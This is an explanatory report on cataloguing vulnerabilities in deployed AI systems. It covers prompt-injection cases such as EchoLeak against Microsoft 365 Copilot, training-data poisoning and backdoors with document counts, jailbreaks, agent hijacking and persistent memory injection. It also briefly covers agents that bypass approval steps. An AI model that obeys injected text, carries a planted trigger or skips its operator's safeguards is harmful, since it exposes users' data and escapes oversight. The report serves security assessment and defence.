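# Assessing and Cataloguing Vulnerabilities in Deployed AI Systems

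## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular computer system that someone can exploit to make it do what its owner does not permit. Engineers have reported and repaired such flaws for decades, mostly on the assumption that each one comes from a programming mistake that can be found and corrected. Systems that use machine learning have many flaws of this kind, but they also have flaws that nobody programmed. When a developer fits a model to a large body of data, the resulting behaviour includes errors that an attacker can learn to provoke. Security specialists disagree about whether these learned errors are vulnerabilities in the usual sense, and their disagreement affects what public databases record and what assessors look for.

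### The parts of a system

People use "AI" both for a model and for the product around it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security, machine-learning and legal experts, uses "model" only for the numbers (parameters) that training produces. In the report, an AI system also includes the preprocessing software, sensors, rules and hardware.

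An assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and the other Office programs, reads a company's mail, answers questions about it and drafts replies. At its centre is a large language model, which takes in text and predicts how it continues. The developer trained the model on an enormous collection of text, called the training data, most of which other people wrote. When an employee asks something, the surrounding software assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives for that one answer. This includes standing instructions from the developer, the employee's words, and any messages and documents that look relevant. A retrieval component, in effect a search engine over the company's own files, finds those messages and documents. The software then displays the model's output or passes it to a tool, such as a function that sends a message. An assistant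 that acts through tools is called an agent. Like any business product, the assistant also has logins, permissions, a web interface, storage and logs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It counts the data, the model, the processes for training and deploying the model, and the wider software as components of an AI system, because an attacker may target any of them.

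### Weakness, vulnerability, attack, incident

A weakness is a type of flaw. MITRE's *New to CWE*, an introduction to the public list of weakness types called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), defines it as a condition in a component that in some circumstances "could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A password written into a program's code is a standard example. In the mail assistant, the obvious weakness is prompt injection, in which the model may treat text as instructions when its operator meant it only as data, as with a message from a stranger. NIST's online glossary gives several definitions of *weakness*. Prompt injection hardly fits the one that covers only poor coding practices, but it does fit another that includes any "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior".

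A vulnerability is one instance of a weakness in one system. In June 2025, the security start-up Aim Security disclosed one in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email, and the assistant could reveal internal information when it processed the email, even if the employee clicked on nothing (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Aim had told Microsoft about the flaw in January. A first fix in April was incomplete, and the full repair took five months.

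An attack is an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. Aim's researchers spent about three months developing an attack, but Microsoft said the underlying flaw had affected no customers. The flaw's public database record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no exploitation.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an incident as an event involving an AI system in which harm occurred. By this definition, EchoLeak was a vulnerability with no known incident. There can also be an incident without a vulnerability. In January 2026 Microsoft found that an ordinary programming error, with no attacker involved, was causing Copilot Chat to summarise emails that their senders had labelled confidential. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential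 Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), describes the result as privacy breaches, but according to CPO Magazine, Microsoft replied that nobody saw a summary of mail they could not already read.

Agents have added another kind of event that involves no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or safeguards without being directed to by the operator or an adversary. (Like other recent US federal documents, it uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.) An example would be a mail assistant that bypassed an approval step to finish its task. The tendency to do this could count as a vulnerability under a definition borrowed by Musser and colleagues, which requires only conditions or behaviour that permit a breach of a security policy, written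 or unwritten. Most usage is narrower and assumes a person who exploits the flaw, but it can still be very broad in other respects. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for example, includes any exploitable weakness that could lead to undesired effects, such as wrong predictions.

### What the attacker wants and can reach

Because of this breadth, a claim that a system is vulnerable means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. One threat model for the mail assistant is a stranger who wants to read the company's contracts, knows which product it uses, and can only send mail. Another is an employee with a valid account who wants a colleague's salary letter and can type questions all day. A third is someone who plants text on the web in the hope that the developer will train on it, and who may have no contact with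 the company. If the assistant handled only notes that its user had written, the stranger would have no way to inject anything, and the same underlying model would be much less of a worry.

Some cases are unclear even with a threat model. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a face-recognition system to identify the wearer. Some people wear them for that purpose and most do not, but the system receives the same picture either way.

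Security engineers usually describe attackers' goals in terms of confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (keeping data and results correct) and availability (keeping the system working). A stranger who gets a contract out of the mail assistant breaches confidentiality. A message that makes the assistant report false payment details breaches integrity, and one that stops it from answering breaches availability. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, extends the scheme from a system's output to its internal parts, covering the integrity of the model, data and software, and the confidentiality of the model and its training data. An outsider who works out from the assistant's answers what its training data contained has therefore breached confidentiality, even without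 access to anyone's mailbox. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, fits the scheme poorly, and Vassilev and colleagues put misuse in a separate category.

Knowledge and access matter to the assessor as well as to the attacker. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, describes the two standard cases. With white-box access, a person can see the model's architecture and parameters and calculate how a change to the input will change the output. With black-box access, they can only send queries and infer the model's behaviour from the answers. A company that rents its mail assistant normally has only black-box access to the model, though it can inspect the assistant's permissions, tools and logs. A black-box test that finds no vulnerability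 is weak evidence of safety, since an attacker who knows more about the system might find one.

### Learned flaws and coding errors

The two Copilot flaws show the difference between an error in code and an error that comes from learning. In the case of the confidential emails, the program failed to apply an existing rule. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft traced the fault to code that let the assistant pick up items from the sent and draft folders despite their labels. The company began rolling out a fix within about two weeks.

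EchoLeak had no such line to correct. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old website flaw in which text that a visitor types into a form reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because databases treat commands and data differently, and a properly built query ensures that the visitor's text is treated as data whatever it contains. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can train it to give some passages more weight than others, but the underlying technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data, and David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

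Microsoft was able to repair EchoLeak because the exploit depended on several conditions in one product, and removing any one of them would stop it. The weakness it exploited remains. In June 2026 Microsoft had to patch SearchLeak, another vulnerability in the same assistant, which the security firm Varonis had discovered. According to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), SearchLeak combined prompt injection with ordinary web flaws and exposed emails and authentication codes.

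A learned flaw is also statistical. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and products commonly choose among them partly at random, so the same message may succeed as an attack on one try and fail on the next. Some ordinary bugs are intermittent too, but an engineer can usually find what triggers them. A model's flaws come from what Musser and colleagues call a "complex interaction between training data and the training algorithm". The results are hard to predict before training, and no one can test the model on every possible input. An assessor therefore has to report how often an attack works, whereas for most software it is enough to show that it works.

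*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to work out how well the established rules for disclosing software flaws would apply to typical machine-learning flaws. It found four differences between the two kinds of flaw.

Repairs to AI systems are partial and expensive. In one competition to protect image classifiers against faint added noise, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent and its training used over a billion images, yet altered pictures still fooled such systems more than half the time. OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3 but decided that it did not justify the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining. Many deployed systems are therefore inherently vulnerable, meaning that the vendor knows of flaws but cannot or will not remove them. A repair can also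 create a new weakness. For example, a defence that stops an attacker from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier to cause the system to detect tanks that are not there.

The third difference Lohn and Hoffman describe is that copies of an AI system may be customised. A phone's face-unlock feature adapts to its owner, so an input that deceives one phone may do nothing to another. For normal software, a security team can look up who has the faulty version and check a digital fingerprint of the patch, but neither check works well when every copy is slightly different. Lastly, they say laboratory exploits are brittle. A pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a recognition system fails if the system recognises the launcher in a single frame taken from the wrong angle. They wrote that attacks on machine learning had so far been less disruptive in the world than in the laboratory,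 and were more useful as warnings than as weapons. Since vendors could do less than usual, Lohn and Hoffman wanted disclosures to inform users too.

The paper dates from March 2022, before prompt injection had a name, and its examples come largely from image recognition. Its account of repairs still holds, and David C reaches much the same view about language models. The claim about brittleness now holds better for some attacks than others. In 2025, Smith and Ingram still found that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real conditions. But Vassilev and colleagues wrote that year that researchers had demonstrated attacks under real-world conditions and that their impact was growing. EchoLeak needed only a delivered email, and GCVE lists its exploitation as automatable. One likely reason for the difference is that a camera angle or a shadow can spoil a painted pattern, whereas text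 arrives in an inbox exactly as the attacker wrote it.

### The case for treating AI as software

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Lai and Spring start instead from the premise that "AI is a type of software system". An attacker who can break into the server a model runs on does not need clever inputs to change its output. Flaws specific to AI therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, and they think AI engineers have neglected the rest. They accept that some AI-specific problems will remain after the ordinary security work is done. Spring also helped to organise the workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

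Others with experience of operational systems also give priority to traditional threats. The National Academies' chapter says these "frequently dominate" the new ones, though this is a committee's judgement and not a count. Smith and Ingram consider break-ins often more practical than mathematical attacks on a model. One of their examples is the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository. The files exploited a format that can run hidden code when a program loads it, which would be just as dangerous if the files held something other than models. But Smith and Ingram assume that the attacker already has access to the computers concerned. Prompt injection may well be easier for a stranger who lacks that access but can send an email.

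NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that AI models should almost never appear in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. It reasons that a model that leaks training data or misreads an altered image is doing inference as designed, and that every model is open to such attacks, so an identifier would not help anyone fix the problem. It places the fault with the application that exposed the model without controls. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because users can track and replace the tampered file.

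NVIDIA also uses the analogy of SQL injection, where the flaw is in the website and not in the database. The analogy is right about who has to act, and David C would not disagree, since he tells developers to limit what an assistant can do after it has read a stranger's mail. But the analogy is wrong about the remedy, because a website's programmer can fix the flaw permanently, while a mail assistant's programmer can only reduce its effects. Vendors in general also don't follow NVIDIA's position when they decide which reports to accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' policies for outsiders who report flaws, and classified 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities named in them. Flaws of the whole system, such as access to another customer's data, were eligible in 91 percent of cases, and flaws specific to models, including data poisoning and model extraction,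 were eligible in more than 80 percent. Vendors were less consistent about problems with features such as content generation.

### Types, instances and single systems

Published work on these flaws includes taxonomies, databases and assessments, which are easy to confuse. A taxonomy classifies types, such as types of weakness in the CWE or types of attack in NIST's taxonomy. NIST (2026) released a new draft of its taxonomy, centred on agents, in November. A database such as CVE records individual vulnerabilities. According to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a specific vulnerability in a specific product gets a CVE identifier once it is publicly known. An assessment examines one system, in a particular configuration, at one time.

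For the company with the mail assistant, a taxonomy is a list of things to test for, including prompt injection. The database records that Copilot had a flaw of this type in 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it. Neither source shows whether a stranger's email would make the company's own assistant, with the documents and tools connected to it, disclose a contract. Someone must test that assistant to find out, and test it again when the vendor changes the model.

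## Which weaknesses come with machine learning itself?

A tester can check the mail assistant's permissions and web interface with established methods. The flaws that come from learning need a separate list, much of which follows from how training works. A developer starts with a model whose parameters are more or less random and shows it examples. A program then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones in the examples. The developer never writes down what the model should do in general, so its behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends on the examples, and therefore on whoever supplied them. Language models and agents have further weaknesses because of how they take in text and what people connect to them.

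### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function f that takes a picture x, in the form of a list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "cat". An adversarial example is a slightly altered picture x + δ that gets a different label:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size that counts as slight. Researchers often define ‖δ‖ as the largest change to any single pixel value. If these values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 allows each to change by up to about 3 percent of that range, which people seldom notice.

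Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compare the new label with the correct one instead of with the model's first answer. They measure robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly under every δ within the limit. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures that the network still labels correctly. The published figures are therefore upper bounds. One standard network in the study labelled about 95 percent of ordinary pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. One of the most robust networks had a robust accuracy of 71 percent.

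Training penalises wrong answers on the examples, and in practice this also produces right answers on similar pictures. But natural pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the loss does not constrain what the network does with the rest. Salvatore and colleagues studied this with small colour pictures, each made up of 3,072 numbers. They collected inputs that a standard network labelled "cat" with more than 90 percent confidence. These inputs look like noise to a person, and the researchers estimated that they varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a given kind of object.

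A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to every point, so any picture of a dog has one of these "cats" nearby. Salvatore and colleagues worked out how close in an idealised case. If the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions, its expected squared distance from a random point is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. With D = 3,072, the result falls from about 500 for small d to about 50 when d equals D. The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and across 18 networks they did, though even the most robust were still at about 250. This is only a correlation. Nobody in the study reduced the dimension directly to see whether robustness followed, so some other effect of robust training could explain both.

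There are several explanations for adversarial examples. An influential one from 2019 attributes them to non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can destroy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. An attacker can then shift one feature by nudging many unrelated ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two explanations: training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its non-robust features, and with fewer features to store, it needs less overlap. The explanations are compatible, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that researchers generally recognize that no single one covers every case.

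An attacker needs control over an input to the deployed model. Knowing the model's parameters makes it easier to find a suitable perturbation δ, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods, which work without the parameters, typically need fewer than a thousand queries. An adversarial example made for one model often also works on another.

The direct harm is to integrity. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tested a model that answers questions about pictures. They had full access to the model and changed each pixel value by at most 1.6 percent. In 38 percent of 469 pairs of pictures, the model then named the object from the attacker's chosen picture, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real object was there. In 81 percent, it at least confirmed that the false object was present. The altered pictures did not have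 to survive compression or resizing, so these rates would probably be lower against a product that processes its images first.

People who attack real systems often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing websites that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or showing pictures of someone else. The formal definition covers only changes with a small δ, so it leaves out masks and other inputs that the operator of such a system has to worry about.

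### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Training does not distinguish the patterns a developer wanted from the patterns someone else planted. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts part of the training data to change what the model learns. The attacker may want to make the model worse at everything, which harms availability, or wrong about a few chosen inputs, which harms integrity. They may also want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase in a text or an object in a photograph. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary quality tests tend to miss the backdoor.

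The documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues list all involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam classifier. Large language models are exposed earlier, during pretraining, when they acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text from an enormous corpus. Much of that corpus comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

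Researchers studying poisoned pretraining used to assume that an attacker controlled some percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models are trained on larger corpora, so poisoning them seemed to require more documents, which made them look safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute for data science and AI).

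Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise, a behaviour they chose because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less probable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

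The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. They contained 420,000 tokens, whereas 0.1 percent of the largest corpus would have been 260 million. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training text. They found the same dependence on the number of documents when they resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German.

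The experiment has limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the corpus themselves. In its own account of the study, Anthropic describes getting documents into the corpus as the main obstacle for a real attacker, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could always make the page longer.

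In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how large that obstacle is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They used stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. They detected comments on 3.4 percent of pages and replaced them with planted ones. Of the planted comments, 72 percent survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of the resulting documents passed the filters developers use to remove poor material. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the corpus. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try almost 200,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

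Whether the poison would survive post-training is less clear. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took models of up to 4 billion parameters through the whole process, from a poisoned corpus to an agent that runs commands on a computer, and the backdoor survived. When they poisoned 0.1 percent of the corpus, the largest agent produced the attacker's command on 10.5 or 92.7 percent of test prompts, depending on the kind of trigger. A prompt counted if at least one of 32 tries succeeded. Smaller amounts of poison were much less effective. In a series of single runs with the harder kind of trigger, the rate fell from 20 percent to 1.4 percent when the number of poisoned documents fell to 2,500. That is still ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed, so 250 documents are probably too few to plant a behaviour like this reliably.

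The follow-up studies also disagree about how model size affects vulnerability. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that larger models lost more of it in post-training. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. Each finding may be correct for what that group planted. All the models were small by current standards, so neither trend is a safe guide to frontier models.

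### Memorised training data

A model's training loss falls when it reproduces its examples, whether or not it has found a general rule behind them. Neural networks can memorise even randomly selected data. Some memorisation also seems to be useful, so it can occur even when a model is trained carefully. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Vitaly Feldman that a learner must memorise the labels of some examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. Real data contain many rare cases. If a hospital's records include a single patient with an unusual condition, a model can get the next such patient right only by retaining something about the first.

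People who can only query a model can still learn about its training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Researchers define success through a game in which a challenger trains a model with or without the record, and the attacker queries the model and guesses which. If both cases are equally likely, random guessing is right half the time, and any advantage over that measures the leak. The attacker usually has some advantage, because a model's loss tends to be lower on its training examples than on new ones.

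The harm is to confidentiality, and it depends on the data. If a model's training set consists of records of patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in it also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Other attacks recover the content of records, or a fact about the whole set, such as the proportion of people in it with some sensitive attribute. If a company trained its mail assistant further on old correspondence, the assistant might include some of it in answers to employees who had no permission to open the original messages.

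An attack's average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an attack identifies ten patients with near certainty but learns nothing about thousands of others. Its average accuracy is barely better than guessing, but it seriously harms those ten patients. A better test is how an attack performs when false positives have to be rare. Vassilev and colleagues report that on this test, a simple comparison of losses performs about as well as a technique that involves training thousands of additional models. Most attacks in this literature target classifiers, though, so the finding is weak evidence about language models.

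### Copying a model through its answers

A company that rents out a model usually keeps its parameters secret, but it must answer customers' queries. Each answer is an example of how the model behaves, and someone who collects enough of them can use them as training data for a copy, an attack called model extraction. The attacker needs only query access, which any paying customer has. Someone with access to the hardware may also learn about the model from signals such as electromagnetic emissions.

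An attacker can copy a very simple model exactly, because each answer gives an equation in the unknown parameters. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first such attacks to Tramèr and colleagues, who copied several types of model, including neural networks, from online services. However, according to Jagielski and colleagues, whom they also cite, exact extraction is theoretically impossible, and even producing a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. One reason exact extraction is impossible is that different sets of parameters can compute the same function, so an attacker cannot tell from the answers which set the original has.

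These limits are only partly reassuring, because an attacker rarely needs a perfect copy. A rough one may be good enough to sell or use in place of the original, at the expense of the developer who paid for the training. The attacker can also study the copy with white-box methods and try the resulting attacks on the original. For example, researchers trained a model to imitate the email filter of the security company Proofpoint, then used what they learned to get messages past the real filter.

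### Jailbreaks

A language model's pretraining corpus contains dangerous information, and the model acquires some ability to reproduce it. Developers then use fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, to teach the model to refuse certain requests. These refusals are learned behaviour. They generalise from the examples to similar requests but may fail on requests that differ in ways the developer did not anticipate, and jailbreaks exploit these failures.

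Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that correctly refused a request containing a forbidden word in plain English, but complied when the same word appeared in a different visual form. A person would have read the two requests as identical. In this respect a jailbreak resembles an adversarial example, and Salvatore and colleagues suspect a common cause. They think it likely that, for any token, an enormous number of meaningless texts would each lead a language model to produce that token next with high probability. However, they have tested their geometric explanation only on images.

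Souly and colleagues provide more direct evidence that refusal depends on the training examples. In another part of their study, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on data that included harmful requests. Most of these requests were split equally between those answered with a refusal and those that contained a trigger and were answered with compliance. The resulting model complied when it saw the trigger and otherwise kept refusing. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of harmless data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result. Because the experimenters controlled part of the training data, this was a backdoor rather than an ordinary jailbreak, but it shows that a model can lose its refusals under one condition and keep them in general.

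A jailbreaker normally controls only their own messages. The harm is misuse, and an assessor who checks only for breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability could overlook it.

### Prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the person who types the message is the attacker. In prompt injection, the user is often the victim, and the attacker is someone whose text the model reads along the way. (Some writers use "prompt injection" for both, and call the version with a third party "indirect".)

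In the mail assistant, the context consists of the developer's instructions s, the employee's question u and the retrieved documents d, all in one sequence of tokens. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token,

P(next token | s, u, d, answer so far),

and the software selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Every token in the sequence can influence the result, whoever wrote it, and no part of the calculation is reserved for commands.

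Developers put special tokens between the parts of the input to mark where each begins, but the model learns what these tokens mean from examples, so their effect is at best a strong tendency. An attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. Fine-tuning also makes models good at following instructions, and the instructions in a stranger's email look much like any others.

Even for a more capable model, it would be difficult to tell which instructions to follow. If an employee asks the assistant to open an email from her manager and do what it says, the assistant should follow the instructions in that email. An outsider could send an email with the same wording. Whether the assistant should follow it depends on whether the sender has the right to give those instructions, which depends on how the company works and may not be clear from the wording alone.

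To exploit this weakness, an attacker has to get text into the model's context. They do not need an account or knowledge of the model's parameters, and they may never see its answer. Images can also be used. In the model that Zhang and colleagues studied, the software converts an image into tokens that enter the same sequence as the text. The attack may harm confidentiality, as with EchoLeak, or integrity or availability.

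*New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), an announcement from the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, refers to real cases in which attackers stole credentials and internal documents or made AI tools take unauthorised actions. It adds that such attacks often require little technical skill. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), cites PoisonedRAG, an experiment on a closely related weakness. Researchers added five malicious documents per question to the collection that a model searched for its answers, and the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. However, the researchers could write to the collection directly, while a stranger who sends an email also needs the retrieval component to select it.

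### What agents add

An agent can turn any of these errors into an action. In a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), NIST separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, from those that come from the machine-learning model inside an agent. The second group includes attacks through hostile data, in training or in use. According to the notice, technical staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have demonstrated agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by injecting instructions.

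Permissions determine how much damage this can do. The mail assistant acts with the employee's authority, so a stranger whose text it obeys can use that authority without logging in. Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy. An assistant that could only read public web pages would be just as easy to confuse, but an attacker would gain little from it.

Many agents save notes about earlier tasks and reload them later. If an injected instruction gets into these notes, it can return in a new session even after the employee has deleted the original email. The Center for Internet Security includes this kind of persistence among its real-world cases. Assessors will miss it if they clear the agent's memory before every test.

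Tools supplied by other companies add both text and code to an AI system. To use a tool, an agent needs a description of it in its context, and the tool's results are added there later. A dishonest supplier can put instructions to the agent in either, and if the tool fetches material from the web, an outsider can put instructions in the results. The tool's software may also have ordinary flaws. Each new tool therefore gives attackers another way into the system, and may give the agent another ability that they can misuse.

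Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries worked, reasoning that a deployed agent encounters a trigger over many turns and users, and that a single executed command is enough. Their backdoored agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary command-line tasks, so a customer comparing the two on normal work would have had no reason to reject the compromised one.

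### Compromised models and datasets

Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most take a finished model from a supplier or a public repository and perhaps fine-tune it, and even the large developers depend on datasets that others collected. Software companies also rely on outside components, but their engineers can at least read the source code of the open ones. A model's parameters are billions of numbers, and no one can tell by reading them what the model will do with a given input. A customer can test a downloaded model, but the tests will not reveal behaviour that depends on a trigger they do not contain.

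An attacker in the supply chain has to control something the victim will later use, such as a dataset, a model file or the training code. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes how the attacks build on one another: poisoned data corrupt the training, a backdoor preserves the result in the parameters, and distributing the model spreads it to everyone downstream. The malicious files on Hugging Face were a simpler case because they contained ordinary hostile code. Vassilev and colleagues mention a much subtler one, in which researchers made a model less accurate on classes of their choice by manipulating only the random numbers used during training.

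Datasets are vulnerable partly because of how people share them. Some very large image collections are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the compiler of the list has checked it. The survey cites an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for around $60. The estimate covers the cost of getting material into the collection, not the material's effect on a model. Depending on that effect, a compromise at this stage could harm any of the properties in the table below.

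In the table, "stage" means the point at which the attacker acts, which may be long before anyone suffers the harm.

| Class | Cause | Life-cycle stage | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Training leaves behaviour on most possible inputs unconstrained | Deployment | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | The model learns planted patterns along with intended ones | Training | Integrity, availability |
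| Backdoors | The model can learn a separate behaviour for a rare pattern | Training, and often deployment to supply the trigger | Mainly integrity; others depending on the planted behaviour |
| Memorised training data | Fitting the examples, especially rare ones, leaves traces of them in the model | Deployment | Confidentiality of the data |
| Model copying | Each answer can serve as a training example for a copy | Deployment | Confidentiality of the model |
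| Jailbreaks | Refusals are learned from examples and generalise imperfectly | Deployment | Protection against misuse |
| Prompt injection | Instructions and data enter the model as one sequence | Deployment | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Agent weaknesses | Permissions, memory and tools turn a model's errors into lasting or outward effects | Deployment | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
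| Compromised supply chain | Users cannot read a model's behaviour from its parameters or check all of its data | Data collection, training, distribution | Any of the above |

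## How do the published taxonomies sort these weaknesses?

Sorting weaknesses by cause helps to explain them, but security workers often need something more specific. A tester wants attacks to try, a team watching for intruders wants to know what an attacker will probably do next, and a developer close to a release wants to know what to fix first. Different organisations have written taxonomies for these readers, and the same flaw can be classified quite differently from one taxonomy to another.

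### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks along five axes: the type of system, the stage of the life cycle at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues compiled it from a literature review, conversations with specialists and their own research, to give the field a common language that later standards could use. They divide systems into predictive ones, such as spam filters, which classify or score their input, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. The attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge make up a threat model, so anyone who classifies an attack properly also has to state what they assume about the attacker. The chapter on generative systems has no separate section on knowledge, so this axis matters less for products like the mail assistant.

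Since March 2025 the taxonomy has had an index that gives each attack an identifier. Ten of the 23 identifiers are for predictive systems only, eight are for generative systems only and five are for both. Most of the headings are attackers' goals, which are to violate availability, integrity or privacy or, with a generative system, to misuse it. Supply-chain attacks have their own heading, although it describes a route into the system.

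Grouping by goal works well for an attack like membership inference, which can only breach privacy. It works less well for language models. Direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text for the model to read, appears under all of these except misuse. Together they fill seven of the twenty lines for generative systems. Each keeps one identifier throughout, whereas model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, has three different identifiers depending on the heading. A tester who reports having covered a certain number of identifiers is therefore giving a figure that depends partly on how NIST happened to number them. (In June 2025 Vassilev and colleagues also acknowledged an error on the index's first page, so some details may change.)

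The index was created because people could not easily refer to one attack in a long document. Vassilev, presenting the 2025 edition, added that companies could use the index to build products that check compliance, and universities could use it to plan courses.

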